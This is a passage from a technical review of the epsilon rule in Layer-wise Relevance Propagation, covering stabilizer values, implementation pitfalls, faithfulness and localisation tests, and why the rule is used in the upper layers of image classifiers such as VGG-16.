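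Software defaults are far smaller. Zennit and Julia-XAI use 10⁻⁶ for the epsilon rule, as does tdhook, a PyTorch package that adapted part of its LRP code from Zennit. At this value, a neuron with a pre-activation of 0.001 retains 99.9% of its relevance. In a plain ReLU network, the default epsilon rule in these packages therefore produces practically the same map as gradient times input. According to Zennit's documentation, users sometimes choose higher values, so ε is not always only a stabilizer.

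| Source | ε | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baldassarre and Azizpour | 10⁻¹⁶ | Guard |
| Montavon | 10⁻⁹ | Guard |
| Zennit, tdhook, Julia-XAI | 10⁻⁶ | Default, in effect a guard |
| Arras and colleagues | 0; 0.001; 0.2 for LRP-prop | Guard |
| Koenen and Wright | 0.01 | Dense layers in a software example |
| Bach and colleagues | 0.01 and 100 | Comparison of a small and a large value |
| *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* | 0.1 | Damping |
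| Montavon | 0.1 or 0.25 times the RMS | Damping |

Only the setting in the last row has a roughly predictable effect on another network. The ε of 100 in Bach and colleagues' comparison can remove a smaller share of a neuron's relevance than the geoscience study's 0.1, because the effect depends on the size of the pre-activation. A neuron with a pre-activation of 200 retains 67% of its relevance at ε = 100, while one with a pre-activation of 0.05 retains 33% at ε = 0.1. The output scores in Montavon's two examples are also on different scales. The digit network gives its first image, a 2, a score of 49.1, and VGG-16 gives "castle" a score of 11.0.

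Differences between software packages seem to matter less than the value of ε. Koenen and Wright compared their own package, innsight, with three others on 1,600 small untrained networks, using 16 random inputs for each. For the epsilon rule, its results differed from those of captum and Zennit by far less than one millionth on average. A few of the differences from the third package, innvestigate, were larger, almost all of them from saturated tanh neurons. Koenen and Wright attribute some of the smaller differences to the packages' different stabilizers. However, the networks were shallow, and the comparison only tested whether the packages compute the same thing, so it doesn't show what happens when two users pick different settings. Readers can't reproduce a paper's heatmaps if it reports using "LRP-ε" without giving ε, its scale and the layers concerned.

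### Errors in the code

It is easy to make the mistake of adding ε without the sign of the pre-activation. This is safe for hidden ReLU neurons, but not for the output neuron, whose score can be negative. Suppose the score is −0.5 and ε is 1. The correct denominator is −1.5, so each contribution is multiplied by −0.5 / −1.5, or one third. Without the sign, the denominator is +0.5 and the factor is −1. This reverses the sign of every message, so red and blue swap throughout the heatmap. If the score is exactly −1, the denominator without the sign is zero.

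Montavon's code omits the sign, but the damping constants apply where this does no harm. The digit example also puts a ReLU on the output scores, which turns negative scores into zeros. Regression networks, which predict a quantity instead of a class, are more exposed. In the Lorenz-63 study, a forecast of a standardised variable will often be negative. If the code followed the printed formula, which omits the sign, forecasts close to −0.1 would have a denominator close to zero. (The formula may only be an abbreviation, and the sign may be present in the code.)

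A second error comes from the sign function, which returns 0 at zero in NumPy and PyTorch. When a neuron's pre-activation is 0, the stabilizer is therefore also 0, and the division becomes 0/0, which gives NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single dead neuron can turn the relevance of every neuron that feeds into it into NaN, and by the next layer usually the entire map. Zennit and tdhook avoid this by treating the sign of 0 as +1.

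Low numerical precision causes a third kind of failure. People often run large networks with 16-bit numbers to save memory. In the standard 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a guard of 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁶ rounds to zero and has no effect. A guard of 10⁻⁶ stays nonzero, unless the hardware replaces such tiny values with zero, but dividing even a relevance of 0.1 by it exceeds the format's maximum of 65,504. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, avoids both problems because it has a much wider range, but it has fewer significant digits. The simplest remedy is to run the backward pass in 32-bit numbers.

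Zennit also has an option to raise only the denominators smaller than ε in magnitude, bringing them up to magnitude ε, instead of adding ε to every denominator. The retention factor is then 1 for every neuron with a pre-activation of at least ε in magnitude, and |z_j| / ε below that. At ε = 1, pre-activations of 5, 1 and 0.1 retain 100%, 100% and 10%, compared with 83%, 50% and 9% under the ordinary rule. This option works well when ε is meant only to guard against very small denominators, because normal neurons lose no relevance. The relevance still changes continuously with the input, since the retention factor has a kink at ε but no jump.

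### Choosing a value

If epsilon only needs to prevent division by zero, a value such as 10⁻⁶ is enough in 32-bit arithmetic. For plain ReLU networks, the map should then match gradient times input almost exactly, which makes the comparison a good test of the code. A mismatch points to a mistake, for instance in how the code treats biases.

Damping takes more work, because no formula gives the right amount. A practical starting point is to record the pre-activations of each layer for a few dozen inputs, so that one can express ε relative to them. The next step is to measure how much relevance the stabilizer absorbs in each layer. Since the fall in total relevance can understate this, a better measure adds up the losses of the individual neurons without regard to sign:

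absorbed share = Σ_j |R_j| · ε / (|z_j| + ε), divided by Σ_j |R_j|

The table applies this to the example network, with ε in multiples of the hidden layer's RMS.

| ε | First input | Second input | Fall in total | Absorbed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 × RMS | 1.05 | 2.95 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 × RMS | 1.33 | 2.60 | 1.8% | 10% |
| 0.25 × RMS | 1.49 | 2.22 | 7.2% | 21% |
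| 1 × RMS | 1.31 | 1.38 | 33% | 48% |

At 0.1 times the RMS, the total has fallen by less than 2%, although the stabilizer has absorbed a tenth of the relevance and the first input has gained a third. tdhook includes a check that stops with an error if the total relevance entering a part of the network differs noticeably from the total leaving it. The check helps find mistakes when ε only prevents division by zero and the biases are zero or excluded. When ε is large enough to damp the relevance, the check will correctly fail almost everywhere, so one would instead log the share that the stabilizer absorbs.

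It then helps to compare maps computed at several values of ε, spaced by factors of about three. A conclusion that holds from 0.03 to 0.3 times the RMS, such as that the network relied on the castle and not on the street lamp, doesn't depend on the choice of ε. If the lamp changes from red to blue within this range, the map supports no conclusion about the lamp without an independent reason to prefer one value. Neither the absorbed share nor the stability of the map provides that reason. A map in which the stabilizer absorbed 20% may be better or worse than one in which it absorbed 50%, and only a test against the network's behaviour can show which is better.

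### Doing without the parameter

Some authors have tried to remove ε by changing the denominator so that it can't become small. Nyiri and Gibaru designed Relative LRP to do this, with no constant to tune. But it conserves relevance only up to a multiplicative factor, and skip connections still require a division that can go wrong. The factor matters little for a heatmap scaled to its strongest pixel, but it means one can't read the relevances directly as parts of the score.

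Another approach is to add up absolute values, which can't cancel. Arras and colleagues included a variant of this kind, LRP-abs, for dividing relevance between a gate and a signal. With the gate of 0.5 and the signal of −0.499, each gets about half. LRP-abs ran with ε = 0.001, whereas LRP-prop had needed 0.2. But both shares are now positive, so they no longer reflect the opposite signs of the two values.

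For a weighted sum without a bias, one can keep the sign by using absolute values only in the denominator:

R_i←j = z_ij / (Σ_k |z_kj|) · R_j

Here k runs over all the lower neurons. No message can be larger than the neuron's relevance. For the neuron with contributions of +3 and −2.99 and a relevance of 1, the messages are now about +0.5 and −0.5, compared with 300 and −299 under LRP-0.

The messages add up to R_j · z_j / Σ_k |z_kj|, so this rule's retention factor is |z_j| / Σ_k |z_kj|. It measures how far the contributions cancel, regardless of their size. The earlier neuron C, with contributions of +0.06 and +0.04, retains everything, while neuron B, with +4 and −3.9, retains 1.3%. The epsilon rule can't distinguish these two because both pairs of contributions sum to 0.1. Multiplying a single neuron's weights by 10 also leaves the new factor unchanged, whereas it changes the epsilon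 rule's factor whether ε is fixed or set relative to the whole layer.

This rule loses much more relevance. If a neuron in a dense layer receives 4,096 contributions of equal size and random sign, its pre-activation will typically be about 64 times the size of one contribution, while the denominator will be 4,096 times that size. The neuron therefore passes on about 1.6% of its relevance, and after three such layers almost nothing is left. Rescaling the map corrects this if all the neurons lose a similar share. If the shares differ, the rule favours neurons whose contributions have the same sign, and treats them as fully reliable even when they respond weakly. The denominator is still zero when all the inputs are zero, so this rule also needs a guard against division by zero.

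## Does a larger epsilon make explanations more faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network computed. The usual test is to remove the features with the highest relevance, for example by setting pixels to zero, and measure how much the network's score changes. If the explanation is faithful, removing these features changes the score more than removing the same number of other features.

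How tidy a map looks doesn't determine whether it passes this test. Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge heatmaps by eye favour methods that match their expectations, even if another method reflects the network more closely. A larger ε makes a map look smoother, but that isn't evidence that the map is more faithful.

### Two small networks with different answers

In the earlier example network without biases, the score is 4. Setting the first input to zero lowers it by 2, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3. LRP-0 gives the inputs relevances of 1 and 3, which understates the first because removing that input switches off hidden neuron B, and the gradient at the original input doesn't reflect this change. At ε = 1 the relevances are 1.5 and 2.17, which is close to the 2:3 ratio of the score drops.

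With biases of −1 for neuron A and +1 for neuron B, the score is 2. Removing the first input lowers it by 1, and removing the second lowers it by 3. These drops equal the LRP-0 relevances because neither removal pushes a hidden neuron below zero. The table gives the first input's value divided by the second's. Here, every positive ε moves this ratio further from the ratio of the drops.

| Network | True effect of removal | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
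|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without biases | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| With biases | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

At ε = 10, the map for the first network ranks the inputs in the wrong order. A removal test that uses only the ranking would detect this error, but it would show no difference between ε = 0 and ε = 1 in either network.

A larger ε therefore does not necessarily make explanations more faithful, and the best value depends on the network. Testing whether a larger ε helps in trained networks requires varying ε while keeping everything else fixed, but most published comparisons test the epsilon rule at one value against other methods. Bach and colleagues compared small and large values only by eye, and Arras and colleagues chose ε for LRP-prop based on numerical stability, not faithfulness.

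### Sensitivity-n

Even with a fixed map, the result of a removal test can depend on how many features one removes. Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with Occlusion-1 on a handwritten zero, using a convolutional network with sigmoid activations. Occlusion-1 sets one pixel at a time to zero and records the change in the score. When they removed pixels in the order given by each map, the Occlusion-1 order changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients order had the larger effect.

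To test this systematically, they defined a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has it if, for every set of n features, the attributions add up to the change in the score when those features become zero:

Σ_(i in the set) R_i = S(x) − S(x with the set at zero)

None of the methods they studied can satisfy this for every n unless the network behaves linearly, because a single number per feature cannot represent how features interact. They therefore measured the correlation between the two sides of the equation. They used 100 random sets of each size, from one feature up to about 80% of them, and averaged the correlation over a thousand inputs per dataset. The networks included dense and convolutional digit classifiers with four activation functions each, two classifiers for photographs, and two for film reviews.

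In tests by Ancona and colleagues, the epsilon rule scored the same as gradient times input with ReLU and failed with sigmoid and softplus. On film reviews, a shallow dense network behaved almost linearly, so all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for nearly every n. Ancona and colleagues treat the stabilizer as negligible, so their results don't show what a larger ε would do.

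The correlation measure would be suitable for comparing several values of ε. If the stabilizer absorbed the same share of every feature's relevance, the total relevance would no longer match the score, but the correlation would stay the same. A change in the correlation would therefore show that ε had altered the relative relevance of the features, not just the total.

### Recurrent networks

Arras and colleagues report some of the best results for the epsilon rule, but they used values of ε so small that the stabilizer can hardly explain those results. In their first experiment, LSTMs with one hidden unit read a sequence of numbers and added or subtracted two of them. A good explanation should assign relevance to those two numbers and almost none to the rest. The researchers trained 50 networks for each task and tested each network on 2,500 sequences.

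LRP-all, which sends all the relevance at a gate to the signal, nearly solved both tasks. For subtraction, its relevances had a correlation of 0.985 with the first number and −0.993 with the second, and 99% of the relevance went to the positions of those two numbers. Gradient times input did about as well. LRP-prop, which divides relevance between the gate and the signal, had correlations of only 0.03 and −0.08. No stabilizer was involved, so whether LRP worked depended on how it treated the gates.

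In the second experiment, Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences and measured the change in accuracy of an LSTM that sorts sentences into five grades of sentiment. They scaled the results so that removing random words scores 0, and removing words ranked by how much the class probability drops when each is left out scores 100. For the first column of results, they started from correctly classified sentences and removed the most relevant words first. For the second, they started from misclassified sentences and removed the least relevant words first, which should raise accuracy if those words counted against the true class.

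| Method | ε | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 0.001 | 97 | 49 |
| Gradient times input | none | 66 | 31 |
| LRP-prop | 0.2 | 15 | 11 |
| LRP-abs | 0.001 | −1 | −1 |

In the first two rows, LRP-all's 31-point lead over gradient times input is more likely to come from how the methods treat gates and saturated neurons than from the stabilizer in LRP-all's epsilon rule. The two methods treat an LSTM's gates and tanh neurons differently even at ε = 0, and an ε of 0.001 absorbs little unless pre-activations are tiny. The low score of LRP-prop isn't evidence against a larger ε either, since LRP-abs used the same small ε as LRP-all and did no better than random removal.

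### Tests with a known answer

Some researchers avoid removal tests by building tasks whose relevant features they know in advance. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, trained networks on small artificial graphs of 8 to 12 nodes. The class of each graph depended on a signal carried by a single node ("needle"), a central node and its neighbours ("hub"), a connected group ("pathway") or a chain of increasing strength ("cascade").

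They then compared four LRP rules (epsilon, alpha-beta, z+ and gamma) on the same trained network for each task. The z+ rule uses only positive contributions, while the gamma rule keeps both signs but gives extra weight to positive contributions. The table shows the average share of absolute relevance on the true signal nodes.

| Task | Epsilon | Gamma | Alpha-beta | z+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 97% | 98% | 84% | 59% |
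| Pathway | 89% | 91% | 68% | 57% |
| Cascade | 87% | 88% | 59% | 56% |
| Needle | 16% | 22% | 21% | 23% |

In the first three tasks, the epsilon and gamma rules always gave the highest relevance to a true signal node, while the other two rules did so in 60% to 64% of graphs. For comparison, a map that spread relevance evenly would put 42% of it on the true nodes in the pathway and cascade tasks, where five of the twelve nodes carry the signal.

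The gap probably arises because the rules treat signs differently. In graphs of the negative class, the signal nodes have strongly negative values. The z+ rule used here sets negative inputs to zero, so it loses much of the evidence in those graphs. The epsilon rule keeps that evidence and would with almost any ε. Higgins and colleagues describe ε as a small stabilizing constant and didn't compare different values of it.

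The scores also vary between experiments. In the needle task, the epsilon rule put 65% of its relevance on the true node in the paper's comparison with other explanation methods, but 16% in the comparison of rules. The network used in the first comparison classified every test graph correctly, while the one used in the second classified only 80% correctly. A network that often misses the signal may be using other nodes, and a faithful map would then show those nodes. A low score can therefore reflect a poor network as well as a poor explanation.

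*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses known physics as the standard for judging explanations instead. The network forecasts the future state of the Lorenz-63 system, and the system's equations give the true derivative of that future state with respect to the present state. Multiplying this derivative by the present state gives a physical counterpart to gradient times input.

This study comes closest to a controlled comparison of two values of ε. In its ReLU network, gradient times input serves as the map for ε = 0, and the other map uses ε = 0.1 in every layer. Across 500 states, the two had a correlation of 0.95, or 0.90 when the study ignored signs. (If the code omits the sign of the pre-activation, as the printed formula does, that may account for part of the difference.)

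Both maps agreed well with the physical reference. Excluding the positive-only rule, methods compared with the reference designed for them had magnitude correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 and got 90% to 100% of the signs right. The stabilizer could therefore have changed the magnitude correlation by at most 0.13, up or down. These ranges do not establish that ε = 0.1 improved the map.

Agreement with physics also isn't the same as faithfulness to the network. The maps differed most from the physical references in the calm parts of the system, where the network's forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even when its internal sensitivities are wrong, and a faithful explanation should then disagree with the physics.

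The study raises a problem for removal tests too. Weather variables depend on one another, so changing one alone can create a state that could never occur. The study also notes that a stable explanation is not always better, because near a tipping point a small change in the input really can have a large effect. A larger ε makes the map smoother, which could hide such an effect.

### Bounds on averages of maps

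A theoretical result may seem to favour some LRP rules over the epsilon rule. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) study how many maps must be averaged to get a stable result. Maps can be averaged over versions of an image with altered colours, which medical imaging researchers often run through a network, or over noisy copies, as in SmoothLRP.

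The analysis treats each layer's backward step as a matrix. Each entry is the share of an upper neuron's relevance that goes to one lower neuron, and multiplying all the layers' matrices gives the relevance map. Ordinary gradients are also a product of matrices, with derivatives in place of shares.

If the copies are independent, the error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for m copies, whichever rule one uses. The constant in front depends on the range of values that a relevance can take. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a number of copies that is enough to keep the error below t with probability 1 − δ:

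m = range² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For gradients, the available bound on the range contains the product of the norms of the weight matrices, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input. Larger weights therefore allow larger gradients. The alpha-beta rule, which Binder and colleagues call LRP-β with α = 1 + β, divides each positive contribution by the sum of the positive ones and each negative contribution by the sum of the negative ones. Nothing can cancel in these denominators, and multiplying all the weights by 10 changes no share. For a network of n layers, with propagation starting from a total relevance of 1, the bound on the range is:

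range = 1, if β = 0

range = 2^(n−1) · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)^(n−1), if β > 0

The epsilon rule has no such guarantee, because its denominator can be much smaller than the contributions. The stabilizer caps each share at |z_ij| / ε, but this cap rises with the weights. At ε = 0.1, the neuron with contributions of +3 and −2.99 and a relevance of 1 sends a message of 27 to its first input. That message grows to 150 if all the neuron's weights are ten times as large, and to 273 if they are a hundred times as large. Under the alpha-beta rule with β = 0, the message is 1 in all three cases.

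In a ReLU network that starts from the score, the dependence on weights appears in the sum over paths. Every gate lies between 0 and 1, so:

|R_i| ≤ |x_i| · Σ_paths |product of the weights|

Raising ε makes the gates smaller, which reduces the range, but it also shrinks the map being estimated. If it made every relevance 100 times smaller, the same number of copies would give the same relative error.

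A bound without weight norms can still be very large. With β = 1 and 16 layers, the range is about 3.2 billion. With β = 0, the range is 1, and 185 copies are enough to estimate the share of relevance in one region of an image to within 0.1, with 95% probability. The formula requires far more copies for a single pixel. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the average relevance per pixel is about 0.00002, and keeping the error within that amount would take more than four billion copies. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since the inequality covers the worst case.

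The theorem describes how fast an average converges but doesn't show that it converges to the right answer. A method that gave every pixel the same relevance for every image would need only one copy, and its map would contain no information about the network. Insensitivity to weights can also be a drawback, and Sixt, Granz and Landgraf criticize certain LRP rules for it. Binder and colleagues use this insensitivity to explain why LRP maps change little when a network's trained weights are replaced with random ones, starting with the top layer.

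The supplement to the conference version, *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026), contains removal tests that vary a rule's parameter, but none that vary ε. The tests average results over 1,000 ImageNet images for each of three networks. Faithfulness declined when β in the alpha-beta rule was too high, or when γ, the extra weight on positive contributions in the gamma rule, was too low. The alpha-beta rule can therefore become less faithful at settings where its bound still does not depend on weight norms.

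The poor results for low γ don't necessarily mean that LRP-0 does badly on these networks. The gamma rule becomes LRP-0 as γ approaches zero, but a "low" γ here can be far from zero. In an example for one of the networks, a γ of 10 was too low and 1,000 was appropriate. Even if LRP-0 did badly, raising ε changes the map differently from raising γ, because the stabilizer reduces all the messages from a neuron by the same percentage.

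### What a test of epsilon would require

The same kind of removal test could show whether a larger ε makes explanations more faithful for a given network. It would apply the epsilon rule to one trained network and one set of images at several values of ε, preferably set as multiples of each layer's typical pre-activation. In a ReLU network, gradient times input would give the result for ε = 0. Removing features in random order would provide a baseline. Because the ranking of ε values can depend on how many features are removed, the test should report the whole curve. It should also try more than one replacement for the removed features, since a black patch may affect the network differently from a blurred one.

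A search that tunes ε along with other settings doesn't isolate the effect of ε unless it includes maps that differ only in ε. Tests of composites have the same problem because they usually change the rule in several layers at once. If a composite that uses the epsilon rule in some layers outperforms LRP-0 applied in every layer, the improvement may come from the rules in the other layers.

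## Why is the rule used in the upper dense layers?

The common advice to use the epsilon rule in the upper dense layers of an image classifier conflates two recommendations. Both are composites that favour positive contributions in the lower convolutional layers, but they differ on which layers should use the epsilon rule and how large ε should be there.

*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer et al., 2019) describes a composite that assigns rules by layer type and had spread among LRP users before anyone measured whether it helped. The dense layers get the epsilon rule with an ε far below 1, or LRP-0. The convolutional layers get the alpha-beta rule, with α set to 1 (the positive-only rule) or 2. The lowest layer often gets the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs.

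Montavon's tutorial assigns rules by depth, following an overview chapter he co-wrote. It recommends LRP-0 for the top layers, the epsilon rule for the middle layers and the gamma rule for the lower layers. The table shows how each recommendation applies to VGG-16, which has five blocks of convolutional layers below three dense layers.

| Part of VGG-16 | Kohlbrenner and colleagues | Montavon |
|---|---|---|
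| Dense layers | Epsilon rule with tiny ε, or LRP-0 | LRP-0 with a guard of 10⁻⁹ |
| Blocks 4 and 5 | Alpha-beta rule | Epsilon rule, ε = 0.25 × RMS |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | Alpha-beta rule | Gamma rule |
| First convolutional layer | Often the flat rule | A special rule for pixels |

With such small values of ε, the two recommendations are nearly equivalent for the dense layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied the epsilon rule to the whole network but left it out of their results table because it gave the same results as LRP-0. The recommendations differ mainly in blocks 4 and 5, where only Montavon uses an ε large enough to change the map.

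Montavon's digit classifier has only dense layers, so his scheme assigns rules by depth, not by layer type. The tutorial's text assigns LRP-0 to the top layer, the epsilon rule to the next one down and the gamma rule to the one below that. But the network has only three sets of weights, and the lowest needs the pixel rule, which leaves two layers for the three other rules. With the layer sizes given, the code applies the epsilon rule to the output layer and the gamma rule to the middle one, and doesn't use LRP-0. The stabilizer doesn't change the map's pattern when it is applied at the output layer.

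The justification must therefore cover both the use of a rule close to LRP-0 in the dense layers and the much larger ε in the upper convolutional layers.

### Dense neurons serve many classes

VGG-16 distinguishes 1,000 classes and has 4,096 neurons in each of its two hidden dense layers, or about four per class. Many of these neurons therefore probably contribute to the scores of several classes. The output layer can separate these classes only by subtracting the contributions of some neurons from those of others.

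Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog. Just below the dense layers, one feature responds to the cat and another to the dog, both with an activation of 1. Dense neuron 1 computes twice the cat feature plus the dog feature, and dense neuron 2 computes the cat feature plus twice the dog feature, so both neurons have an activation of 3. The cat score is twice neuron 1 minus neuron 2, and the dog score is twice neuron 2 minus neuron 1.

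The cat score is three times the cat feature, because the dog feature's contributions through the two neurons cancel. LRP-0 assigns a relevance of 6 to neuron 1 and −3 to neuron 2. The cat feature then receives 4 − 1 = 3, and the dog feature receives 2 − 2 = 0. A positive-only rule assigns the whole relevance of 3 to neuron 1 and none to neuron 2, so the cat feature receives 2 and the dog feature receives 1.

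| Rule in the dense layers | Cat score: cat feature, dog feature | Dog score: cat feature, dog feature |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Positive contributions only | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

The positive-only rule assigns a third of the relevance for "cat" to the dog feature, although removing that feature would not change the cat score. Negative contributions are needed here to tell the classes apart, and LRP-0 keeps them.

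The same example shows why ε should be small. If the cat feature is only 0.2 and the dog feature is still 1, the two dense neurons have activations of 1.4 and 2.2, and the cat score is 0.6. Propagating relevance from these neurons to the features with ε = 0.01 gives the cat feature about 0.595 and the dog feature −0.005, close to the correct 0.6 and 0. With ε = 1, they get 0.33 and −0.21. The stabilizer damps the two neurons by different percentages, so their messages to the dog feature no longer cancel, and the dog appears in the map as evidence against the cat. Strong damping can therefore misrepresent how a dense layer separates classes, even if the rule keeps the signs.

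Another problem with the alpha-beta rule, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out, is that it assumes positive activations, while a class score at the output can be negative, in which case all the relevance may change sign. If an output neuron receives +3 and −5, its score is −2, and LRP-0 gives the inputs relevances of +3 and −5. A positive-only rule assigns the whole −2 to the input that contributed +3, so a feature that supported the class appears in blue.

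### Few layers and no spatial layout

A rule close to LRP-0 also has the gradient's noise. The usual justification for using it in the dense layers is that a network has few of them, so the noise has little chance to build up. In the idealised random networks of Balduzzi and colleagues, the correlation between the gradients at two inputs halves with every layer. VGG-16's two hidden dense layers would leave a correlation of 0.25, and all 15 of its hidden layers would leave about 0.00003. Trained networks should preserve more of the correlation, but even in the idealised case the dense layers cause only a small part of the loss. But 0.25 is still far from 1, so the argument supports LRP-0 in two or three dense layers and becomes weaker with each additional one.

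The third argument is that neurons in the dense layers have no spatial positions. In VGG-16, the top convolutional block still outputs 512 features at each of 7 × 7 positions, and neighbouring neurons in the convolutional layers respond to adjacent parts of the image. Samek and colleagues argue that in these layers it can be hard to identify the positive or negative effect of each pixel, and more practical to assign relevance to a group of pixels. Favouring positive contributions produces this grouping. This reason for favouring them does not apply in the dense layers, where there are no neighbours to group.

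The flat rule shows the danger of smoothing here. In the lowest dense layer, it would give all 25,088 values the same relevance and erase the location of the object. For this reason, Kohlbrenner and colleagues call the rule unsuitable for dense layers. This is a reason to avoid smoothing, but it doesn't show which of the other rules is best.

They do have a more direct illustration of how much the dense layers contribute. For a picture with a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, they used the flat rule in every convolutional and pooling layer of VGG-16 and a rule close to LRP-0 in the dense layers. In this set-up, the convolutional layers do nothing but spread relevance over their receptive fields. The map for "tiger cat" was coarse, but it marked the region with the cat. The positive-only rule in every layer marked much the same areas for both animals. The dense layers thus held enough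 information to locate the cat, and a rule that kept negative contributions recovered it. (The evidence consists of this picture and a few others in an appendix, which the reader has to judge by eye.)

### A larger epsilon in the convolutions

The large ε that Montavon uses in blocks 4 and 5 needs a different justification, which is that stacked convolutions add variation with little bearing on the class. A convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions, 784 in block 4 and 196 in block 5. A filter that responds strongly to a castle tower at one position may respond faintly at many others, and under LRP-0 each faint response passes on its full derivative.

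Suppose a filter in block 5 has a pre-activation of 5 at one position and 0.05 at the other 195. If every filter in the layer has this pattern, the RMS is 0.36, and setting ε to a quarter of that gives 0.09. The strong position then retains 98% of its relevance, and the weak ones retain 36%. If this happens in all six convolutional layers of the two blocks, a path through strong positions retains 90% of its relevance, and a path through weak ones retains 0.2%.

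This filtering is effective, but it helps only if the faint responses are noise. A network could recognise grass or brickwork from many faint responses that add up, and a large ε would then remove evidence that the network used. Samek and colleagues report that the epsilon rule worked well for them in dense layers and in the topmost convolutional layers, but they base this on experience rather than measurements. They would reserve LRP-0 for simple functions, such as the very top of a network.

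Using the epsilon rule in every layer of VGG-16 damped too much of the relevance, which left the map of the castle overly sparse. Montavon switches to the gamma rule in block 3 to cover whole features rather than only their strongest pixels.

### How positive-only rules lose the class

The cat and dog example had only one layer of mixing. Suppose the layers below mix their inputs in the same way, and we apply a positive-only rule to them too. The relevance for "cat", which was split 2 to 1 between the two features, is split 5 to 4 one layer further down, then 14 to 13, and after two more layers 122 to 121. The relevance for "dog" also approaches an even split, with the larger share on the other feature, so the two maps become almost identical.

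Sixt, Granz and Landgraf prove a general version of this in *When Explanations Lie*. Under this rule, the layers' matrices have no negative entries, and under mild conditions their product approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same pattern. The relevance that starts at the top can then change only the map's sign and strength, which a rescaled heatmap doesn't show.

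To measure how fast this happens, they replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated both downwards and compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors are parallel. They used 200 images and three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers. Even in the small network, the positive-only rule reached a median similarity above 0.999999. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 also converged, but LRP-0 didn't, because it is equivalent to gradient times input.

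The loss is also visible in finished maps. Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. Methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On one picture, the positive-only rule gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

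*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that randomizing a network's weights barely changes the maps many such methods produce, but interprets these maps as representing the input information the network used in its decision, rather than a score for each input. The maps may therefore still be useful for some purposes, but they don't help someone who wants to know why the network answered "cat" and not "dog".

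### How much the dense layers restore

In a composite that uses LRP-0 or a tiny ε in the dense layers, the relevance that reaches the convolutional layers still depends on the class. Sixt and colleagues confirmed this for VGG-16 with a composite of LRP-0 and the alpha-beta rule. The maps changed when they randomized the network's weights.

However, the change was coarse, because the map kept the same structure and only its strength varied from region to region. Convergence starts again where the alpha-beta rule starts, and in convolutional layers it happens partly within each location. If it were complete and the locations did not overlap, the class would control only 49 numbers in VGG-16, one for each of the 7 × 7 positions, and each number would set the strength and sign of a fixed pattern. The map could show that the left half of the picture counts for "cat" and the right half against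 it, but not that the whiskers matter for one class and the ears for another.

Montavon's scheme should do better on this point, although Sixt and colleagues did not test it. The epsilon rule keeps negative contributions through blocks 5 and 4, so information about the class can reach a grid of 28 × 28 positions before the scheme switches to the gamma rule. The gamma rule also keeps negative contributions but gives them less relative weight. Keeping negative contributions is a second possible reason to use the epsilon rule in the upper convolutions, but it supports any rule that keeps signs, whatever the size of ε.

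The benefit depends on the architecture. ResNet-50 has a single dense layer, and below it a step that averages each feature over all 7 × 7 positions. Sixt and colleagues explain that this step gives every position the same gradient, so the dense layer can't single out a region through the gradient. The convolutional layers just below cover a large part of this small grid, and relevance from different positions mixes quickly. In this network, the composite did not prevent convergence across the whole image. Advice based on VGG-16, which has three dense layers, therefore doesn't apply to every image classifier.

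### The localisation test

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the composite by measuring how much relevance falls on the object in photographs where people had drawn a box around each object. For VGG-16, they used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each labelled with one class. For CaffeNet, a shallower network, they used about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, which often show objects of several classes and so gave about 15,000 pairs of an image and a class.

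The measure is the positive relevance inside the box divided by all the positive relevance in the image:

μ = R_in / R_tot

A large box collects a lot of relevance even from a map that contains no information, so a second score multiplies μ by the area of the image divided by the area of the box:

μ_w = μ · S_tot / S_in

A map with the same relevance everywhere has a μ_w of 1. If a box covers a quarter of the image and receives half the positive relevance, μ is 0.5 and μ_w is 2. The table gives the averages.

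| Dense layers | Convolutional layers | VOC: μ_w | VOC: μ | ImageNet: μ_w | ImageNet: μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | LRP-0 | 2.13 | 48.0% | 1.35 | 63.2% |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1 | Alpha-beta, α = 1 | 1.49 | 40.3% | 1.61 | 69.9% |
| Tiny ε or LRP-0 | Alpha-beta, α = 1 | 2.66 | 53.9% | 1.70 | 69.0% |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2 | Alpha-beta, α = 2 | 1.84 | 45.2% | 1.70 | 70.6% |
| Tiny ε or LRP-0 | Alpha-beta, α = 2 | 2.48 | 50.4% | 1.80 | 69.3% |
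| Same relevance everywhere | | 1.00 | 32.2% | 1.00 | 54.7% |

The first row also represents using the epsilon rule in every layer, which gave identical results. The composite has the higher μ_w on both datasets. Its best version, with α = 2 and the flat rule in the lowest layer, reached 2.72 on VOC and 1.90 on ImageNet.

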